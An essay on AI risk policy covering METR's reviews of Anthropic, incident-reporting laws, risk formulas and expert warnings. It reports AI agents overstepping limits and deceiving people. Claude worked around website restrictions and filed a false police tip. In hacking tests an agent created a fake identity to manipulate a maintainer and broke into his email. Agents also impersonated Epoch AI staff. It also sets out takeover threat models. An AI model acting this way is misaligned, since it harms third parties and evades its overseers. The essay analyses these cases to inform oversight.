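Outside reviewers have found faults in these reports even when they agreed with the conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the relevant tests had become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

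METR (2026) concluded that this evidence did not adequately support the claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the claim, because its own tests and several weeks of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in any important field. For an unreleased model, there would have been no evidence from public use.

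METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

### Three measures of AI-led research

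In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures that every frontier company could publish regularly: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders can't work out any of these from a model's test scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already argued that only evidence from within AI companies can show how much AI speeds up their research.

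Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research, according to a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). By May, Claude had already written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The two figures are compatible, because a person can decide what to build and have a model write the code. But a company could quote the larger number to sound advanced or the smaller one to sound cautious, so a shared definition would be useful.

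Figures from one company at one point in time reveal little about the industry. They will become more useful if Anthropic repeats the measurements, its competitors adopt the same definitions, and an independent party checks the results.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR came closest to such a check in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of two or three people's full-time work at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR also saw forecasts of how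 a future model would score.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation used Anthropic's capability index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

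When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

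The evidence that progress accelerated depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation doesn't fit the data once the internal models are included, so outsiders who followed every public release could still have missed the acceleration.

### The missing evidence

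Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to say when Anthropic did so. The report states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might show whether progress will keep accelerating or soon slow down.

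METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted material, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on November 27. Anthropic refused a week later in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for keeping secrets out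 of print but argued that Anthropic could still show the full report to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. The danger of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish, but a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential reading. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let members read the report in a secure room.

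Companies also have to tell investors about important risks. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 cannot confirm or rule this out, because its margin of error extends well above and below two. For now, Anthropic holds the evidence and decides whether it has met the threshold.

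### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which is not made public.

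The computing threshold may already be too high. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The law still covers a company that has trained one larger model, but the company must publish reports only for models above the threshold. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027.

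As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law but gives companies less time to report an incident. The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only if the developer places the model on the European market. The law's preamble exempts models for purely internal use but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so how the law applies to a model like Model 2 is open to dispute.

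| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
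| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026; models sold before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly for a large company. 吕 reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes, and 3% of its annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion. A company that cares about its reputation may obey the American laws anyway, but the fines alone would not be enough to make it comply.

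SB 53 also protects some employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The law covers reports to officials and managers but not conversations with journalists, so it would do little for the people who spoke to Axios.

The federal government has been more secretive. Government agencies had an August 1 deadline for a classified process to measure frontier models, and officials can use a classified score in their decisions without the public learning anything from it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives were already asking in June for clear rules to replace case-by-case decisions on who may use a model. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that companies could "game" the benchmarks behind such rules.

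Britain relies on AI companies' cooperation to learn about their models. The MP David Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. In his reply to parliament on December 3, the minister Chris Elmore said that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before their deployment, but he did not mention the pause (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). In September, however, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

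### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

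In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

None of the three laws would clearly have required a faster report. Most of SB 53's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder does not fit. New York's definition is similar, and the EU's serious incidents involve harms such as death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

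Even if the tip had qualified, a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the two months in which nobody was looking. Anthropic had missed other incidents in the same way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an evaluation gave Anthropic's models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that in three cases a model hacked a real website. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies announced their incidents about a week apart.

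That sequence is a good reason to report minor incidents too. Anthropic knew what to look for because of OpenAI's disclosure, and then found it. A law could require companies to monitor their agents' actions and report near misses, perhaps confidentially. But if companies had to report every agent that ignored an instruction on a website, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read and would have to choose which ones to investigate.

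### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that transparency alone was no longer enough and called for binding rules. He proposed specific rules in late November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

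The evaluators would add the most to what outsiders know, because they could see a model like Model 2 while staff were starting to use it, instead of reading about it later. METR's visit is the nearest precedent, but Anthropic invited METR for a fixed period and could edit what METR published. Anthropic said in September that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A law could require such access at companies that would never volunteer it, and could let someone other than the company decide what to redact.

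The waiting period would also help a little. METR's assessment took about 78 days, not counting writing and publication, so a similar study would barely fit within the period.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Both points matter for disclosure, because a weak federal law that overrode the states could remove California's reporting rules, and lawsuits sometimes force companies to produce documents that no regulator has requested.

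### Capture, secrets, security and staff

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by hindering competitors. There are grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies and a rule that slows everyone down could preserve its lead. It can also afford lawyers and auditors that a new company cannot.

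The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A limit on training could protect the companies already ahead, but inspectors with access to Anthropic's internal data would burden Anthropic, and a law that applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would spare most start-ups. Lawmakers can guard against capture by writing the details themselves and keeping the evaluators independent. That independence needs attention in Britain too. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected to Matt Clifford remaining chair of a public research funder while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

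Trade secrets make disclosure difficult, because a technique that strengthens one company's models would also strengthen those of a less careful company. This is a reason to keep some details from the public, and perhaps from evaluators who might later join a competitor, but not to let the company alone decide what a government may see. SB 53 offers a partial solution. It lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the company must describe what it removed, explain why and keep the full version for five years.

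More access also creates more risks. Each evaluator with an account inside a company is another person a spy could bribe or a thief could steal a password from. The tests themselves can cause incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, which AISI had tested with its safeguards removed and with internet access. Outside testers therefore need containment at least as good as the companies', which has itself been inadequate.

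Governments may also lack the staff. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company. If regulators wanted similar studies of three risks at six companies twice a year, they would need 36 studies a year, which would take about 21 people working full time. Any government could pay that many people, but finding them would be harder, because those who can interpret a frontier company's internal data are mostly people frontier companies want to hire.

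## Does not knowing amount to a catastrophic risk?

Not knowing what a model can do, or who is using it, doesn't harm anyone by itself. Harm occurs when a person exploits an ability the developer missed, or the model uses that ability during a task, and nobody responds in time.

Knowledge is still valuable because it lets people keep a system out of situations it handles badly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six self-driving cars that perform equally well on average. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so each owner can avoid the conditions the car handles badly. Two of the others fail in ways that no simple formula can capture. The predictable cars are therefore safer to own. Measuring how much risk comes from ignorance about AI requires the same kind of comparison, between a model its developer understands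 and an equally capable model its developer doesn't.

### Misuse as a product

Several things have to go wrong together before someone can misuse an ability that the developer has missed. A rough estimate multiplies them:

expected successes a year = c × n × u × s

Here c is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, n is the number of attempts per year to use it, u is the share of attempts that nobody detects, and s is the share of undetected attempts that succeed. The formula assumes that someone stops every detected attempt, which is optimistic after Tumbler Ridge.

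Nobody has measured these quantities for a catastrophic attack, so the figures here are invented. With a 5% chance of an unnoticed ability, 10 attempts a year, 20% of them undetected and 10% of those successful, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years on average.

| Change to the invented example | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
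| No change | 0.01 |
| The chance of the ability rises from 5% to 50% | 0.1 |
| Attempts rise from 10 to 1,000 | 1 |
| Nobody detects any attempt | 0.05 |
| The success rate falls from 10% to 1% | 0.001 |
| The developer knows about the ability, and only 5% of attempts escape detection | 0.0025 |

Three of the factors are percentages and cannot go above 100%, so losing all visibility into use makes the original result at most five times worse. The number of attempts has no such limit, which is one reason cheap models matter as well as strong ones.

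The last row comes closest to the claim that ignorance makes catastrophe more likely. The model is just as likely to have the ability, but a developer who knows about it catches more of the people who try to use it. In this example, ignorance accounts for three quarters of the risk. It would account for much less if the developer's monitoring were poor even when it knew about the ability, or if most attacks used downloaded copies that no developer can monitor.

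Real data exist for only part of the formula. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If its monitoring caught 80% of such accounts, it missed 208; if it caught half, it missed 832. Presumably few of the people behind those accounts wanted to kill anyone, so the number of attempts at mass harm is far smaller and even less certain.

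### Where the formula goes wrong

An average of 0.01 successful attacks a year combines a 95% chance that the model lacks the ability and no attack ever succeeds with a 5% chance that it has the ability and an attack succeeds about every five years. It takes a long time to find out which is true, because even if the model had the ability, there would be a 67% chance of two years without a successful attack.

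Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors rise together. Suppose two of the ten attackers are experts who always escape detection and succeed half the time. The other eight are amateurs whom the company always catches and who would have failed anyway. Across all ten, 20% escape detection and 10% are good enough to succeed, as before. But the expected number of successes is now 0.05 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.05 a year, five times the earlier figure. In practice, multiplying averages probably underestimates the risk in the same way, because competent attackers tend to be good at hiding. A missed ability also makes detection worse, since nobody builds a filter for something they don't know the model can do.

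The size of each attack also matters. Suppose nine out of ten successful attacks kill ten people and the tenth kills a million. At 0.01 successes a year, attacks would kill about 1,000 people a year on average, nearly all of them in an event that happens once in a thousand years. People could see only small attacks for centuries and learn almost nothing about the large one.

The formula doesn't cover harm that agents cause without a malicious user. Epoch AI caught agents on its website impersonating its staff, which nobody had asked them to do. The risk of this kind of harm depends on the number of tasks agents carry out, which is very large, multiplied by the chance that an agent takes a dangerous route to its goal on any one task.

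Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, wrote a separate formula for the extreme case, in which AI systems take control of the world and cause a catastrophe:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

The first term is the probability that a system can take over. It depends on six characteristics, which are the system's abilities to make itself more intelligent, plan, manipulate people, hack, develop technology and do economically valuable work. The second term depends on a seventh characteristic, whether the system has goals that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe. If either term is zero, the risk is zero. Baum gave no numbers because the theory is too uncertain. Separating the terms is useful mainly as a reminder that a company has to investigate both, since it could measure all six abilities perfectly and still know little about the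 system's goals.

### Hendrycks and Kolt on how disaster could come

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four sources of disaster: people who use AI to do harm, races between companies or countries, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape control. Ignorance is usually part of the cause of accidents and loss of control, but a race can end badly even if everyone involved understands the danger, because each competitor may be more afraid of losing than of an accident.

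Hendrycks and colleagues' main point about malicious use is that one person can be enough to cause a catastrophe. They open with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Such people are rare, but they too would have access to a technology that is available to everyone. A single reckless group could also be enough. If a thousand groups each had a 0.1% chance of publishing a dangerous model, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that they can list only the dangers they foresee, and that AI might help someone create a weapon nobody has imagined.

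The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) bases a theory of regulation on that last possibility. Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event with extreme consequences that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. An "algorithmic black swan" is such an event caused by AI. Kolt argues that technical progress is erratic, that people see only the abilities they test for, and that dangers can therefore appear as suddenly as abilities do. Companies have little reason to prepare, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Lawmakers also tend to neglect risks that look improbable or are hard to quantify.

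Kolt's comparisons fit the evidence on AI better than the theory does. Two of Kolt's black swans are the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for decades but could not predict when it would come or which virus would cause it. The leap in hacking in 2026 also surprised people mainly by its timing. This makes Kolt's advice more practical than the name "black swan" suggests, because governments can prepare for a known type of disaster without knowing when it will happen. A danger that nobody has imagined may well exist, but the evidence so far gives no way to estimate how likely it is.

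### From a missed ability to a pandemic

A biological catastrophe could begin with a small group that wants to cause a pandemic but lacks the skill. A developer releases a model without realising how much practical help it gives. The group uses a downloaded copy, so no company sees its questions. The group must still obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the pathogen, which then has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it.

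An epidemic, the end of this chain, is the most frightening part because it can do its worst damage in places the attacker never chose, which a cyberattack rarely does. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

Developers' ignorance matters for the first two steps, the release and the hidden use, but has little effect on the later ones. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not anyone knows what the latest model can do, and skill at the laboratory bench is hard to get from text. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths. The trial in which novices with AI did no better than those with only the internet also suggests that practical skill is hard to acquire, though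 it tested models from mid-2025.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger is proportional to the number of people who could create a pathogen. They cite an estimate of about 30,000 such people and think AI assistants could make that number many times larger. This holds only if the newcomers would be as likely to do harm as the experts, who have spent years in a profession with strict rules and colleagues who might notice misuse. Newcomers could be more likely to do harm because nobody has vetted them, or they could be harmless, since most would never try to create a pathogen.

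Past safety gives little reassurance if the number of people able to cause a pandemic grows a great deal. Suppose there had been 30,000 such people for ten years and none had caused one. By the same rule of thumb used for failed tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 people a year. Among 3 million capable people, that rate would mean 30 attempts a year that end in a pandemic. The real figure is almost certainly far lower, perhaps close to zero, but ten years without such a pandemic cannot establish that.

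### From a missed ability to a failure of infrastructure

Claude Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking skill. The cyber route to catastrophe could begin with a larger jump that the developer underestimates. A criminal group or a government might then steal the model, or use a downloadable one that has caught up, to find a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. The attackers could exploit it everywhere before the software's maker can release a fix.

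That would be very expensive, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread around the world from Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies without killing people on a large scale. To cause mass deaths, an attack would have to cut off power, water, hospital care or food distribution across a wide area for weeks. But operators can often run equipment by hand, restore systems from backups and replace broken parts. Utilities also use different equipment, so one flaw seldom disables all of them.

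Not knowing what a model can do is more harmful here than on the biological route, because defenders can respond quickly if they have warning. Software makers can then fix flaws before attackers exploit them, as Anthropic's partners did with early access to Mythos Preview. If the developer fails to notice that a model can find such flaws, defenders lose that time. But even after a fix is ready, hospitals and water plants can still take months to install it, and knowing more about the model doesn't shorten that delay.

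### Christiano's and Hinton's warnings

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, led AI safety at a US government institute and has recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening the first lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought the chance of this was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

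A week later he gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Without a slowdown, he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year. Together, these figures imply that he gives superintelligence at least a 30% chance of taking over soon after it arrives, assuming nothing weaker could take over.

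Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, spoke at the same event. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his view that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton compared controlling it to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult. He also said that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

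Christiano's evidence included an incident from the British government's hacking tests. A Claude agent had posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its challenge, and the project's human maintainer stood in its way. The agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The incident is good evidence that a model can combine hacking and manipulation, two of the abilities on Baum's list, to get past a person. It is weaker evidence that models seek power for its own sake, because the agent was trying to finish a task.

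Only part of Christiano's argument concerns gaps in knowledge. He expects superintelligence, so it would hardly surprise him. But he says the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He also fears theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who stole a model would be using it out of the developer's sight. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take months and possibly as long as a year.

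His percentages are one expert's judgment, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that his view on pausing is not widely held. But he has worked on the problem for years inside a company, in government and at his own research centre, and he is criticising the practices of a company whose foundation he helps to govern. His warning is worth taking seriously, even though the 10% figure is not a measurement.

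### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. On this view, the harm a model does depends on more than its capability. Someone also has to build a product around the model, give it access to important systems and keep using it after it makes mistakes. Companies, customers and regulators can intervene at each of these points.

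Their separate argument about misuse is that a persuasive email may have the same text whether it is used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a model asked to write one has no way to distinguish the two uses. Making the model safer therefore does little, and most of the protection has to come from spam filters, secure browsers and staff who check before they transfer money. If that is right, it matters less whether a developer foresaw the model's skill at writing such emails, because these defences work against deceptive emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

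The point about access is persuasive for hospitals, banks and power companies, which can refuse to give a new system control, but much less so for attackers, who need nobody's permission and don't wait for a product to mature. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Anthropic's staff were relying on Model 2 before outsiders knew it existed, which supports the objection to that claim.

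Narayanan and Kapoor have replied that slow adoption was never their answer to misuse. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about safety depends on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They object to "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, because it relies on one barrier that a single theft or publication of weights defeats, whereas resilience puts many defences in many places. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

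Resilience measures such as backups, spare equipment, disease surveillance and hospital capacity are useful even against attacks that nobody predicted. But choosing which ones to build still requires some idea of what is coming. They also take longer to build than a model does, and open-weight models lag the leading models by only about half a year. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about which defences would last, but those defences may not be ready in time.

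### The objection to superintelligence

Other critics think the catastrophic step in the argument has no technical basis. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. In Newport's view, AI companies avoid this difficulty by claiming their models will work out how to improve themselves. The idea goes back to the 1960s and, he argues, lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with technical details.

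Newport reasonably objects that "we cannot predict what the next model will do" doesn't imply "the next model might take over the world". Being unable to predict what will happen doesn't make every outcome plausible. Anyone who argues from the first claim to the second has to explain how a takeover could happen.

The evidence is less favorable to the claim about self-improvement. Figures from Anthropic and METR on AI's part in research show that AI is already contributing to its own improvement. They don't show that superintelligence is possible, but a critic now has to explain why that process will stop before it produces anything dangerous. Newport's objection also applies only to loss of control, because an attacker doesn't need a superintelligent model to break into hospitals.

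### What flat figures can show

If new abilities quickly led to harm, some of it should be visible by now. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos took in June and September 2026. The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident showed no detectable increase after Claude Fable 5 launched in June.

This is decent evidence that a stronger model doesn't immediately cause a wave of ordinary crime. Criminals who can easily attack millions of people usually do, and a doubling of such attacks would probably have shown up in the poll.

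The polls cannot rule out smaller changes. If, for example, each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident, any rise of less than about 2.6 percentage points would have been within the margin of error. The polls would most likely have missed a two-point rise, which would mean more than five million additional victims. People also don't always know that someone has stolen their data, and the most capable attackers tend to target companies and governments, which the polls didn't cover.

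The poll is far weaker evidence about a rare disaster. If a catastrophic attack had a 10% chance of happening in any given year, any three months would have a 97% chance of passing without one. Someone who thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 10% or zero should lower the probability that it is 10% from 50% to about 49% after three months without an attack. Those three months would be very surprising only if an attack had been nearly certain.

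*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total. According to the reports, AI did some of the attack work itself in 45% of the 2026 cases, up from 16% in 2025.

The two findings are compatible, since a survey of the general public would not detect a few hundred attacks. The database counts published reports, so its total also rises when journalists and security firms give AI more attention, and only 57 of its 289 entries come from two or more independent publishers. Together, the figures suggest that attackers are using AI more and giving it more of the work, without much effect so far on ordinary people. They provide little evidence about a catastrophic attack, for which the useful evidence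 would be near misses at power companies, laboratories and AI developers.

### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is this thin, the result often depends on who has to prove their case. Usually it is whoever wants to restrict someone else. Medicines are an exception, because a company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. AI companies have mostly worked under the usual rule, and many of their critics want something closer to the rule for medicines.

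Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, gives a reason to move the burden towards developers. Courts often hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. Developers are best placed to foresee what their models might do, but every test they run creates a record of what they knew, so the law can reward them for not testing. Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that no one should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could overturn these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, having independent parties test it on realistic uses, and releasing the data and code so that others can check the results.

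This would work well for a self-driving car or a hiring tool, where harms are limited and courts can compensate the victims. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for a million deaths, and one that would be bankrupted by a thousand has nothing more to lose from a million. Tests cannot rule out an ability, so a law that required proof of its absence would amount to a ban. It is reasonable to ask a developer for evidence that it looked hard for dangerous abilities, that its safeguards held up when outsiders attacked them, and that it would notice if they failed.

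In 2024, Baum recommended watching AI for changes in the characteristics that a takeover would require, and taking stronger measures only if warning signs appeared. Several have since appeared. Models now score too high on the public hacking tests for those tests to measure further progress. They also do a growing share of AI research, and they have manipulated a person who was in the way. This doesn't show that a takeover is near, and the evidence on dangerous goals is much weaker than the evidence on abilities. But someone who accepted Baum's policy in 2024 has good reason to support stronger measures in 2026.

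Waiting for evidence also works only if someone can see the signs, so a government that chooses this policy first needs to get access to the evidence. People who favour gathering evidence should therefore be among the strongest supporters of outside evaluators and incident reports.

Kolt leans further towards precaution and wants officials to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. A simple calculation shows the appeal. If delaying a model cost $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. But if the supposed loss is $100 trillion, a reduction of 0.002 points is enough. No experiment could detect so small a change or refute someone who claimed it, so people could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster.

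Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies based on the estimated probability of a catastrophe. They want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a goal in its own right. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, takes their work to imply that laws against the catastrophic harms of future AI would be premature and aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The comparison supports caution about detailed rules. It is less helpful about speed, because people had most of a century to adapt to steam before electricity arrived, whereas METR's assessment of one AI company went out of date within months.

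Precaution and the demand for evidence conflict less if the evidence required for a measure depends on how burdensome it is and whether it can be undone. Keeping logs, admitting evaluators and delaying a release by a few weeks are fairly small burdens, and a government can drop these requirements if the danger turns out to be small. They also produce evidence, so it is reasonable to require them based on a plausible argument. A long or permanent ban on training would give up medical and scientific benefits that may be very large, so its supporters should have to provide much stronger evidence. Likewise, a company that publishes the weights of its strongest model can never undo that, so it should have to offer better evidence of safety than a company that can switch its model off.

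### A risk in itself, a multiplier or an ordinary problem

Calling the two gaps a catastrophic risk in themselves means that people are already in danger because they are building systems they don't understand and can't see in use. The product formula counts against this. If models had no ability that could cause mass harm, or if that ability were never used, complete ignorance would be harmless. The description fits better for a model that might act against people's intentions. A company that can't tell whether its model is safe but keeps giving it more access is taking a serious risk, even if the model later turns out to be harmless. However, Christiano and Newport disagree about whether there is any real hazard of this kind.

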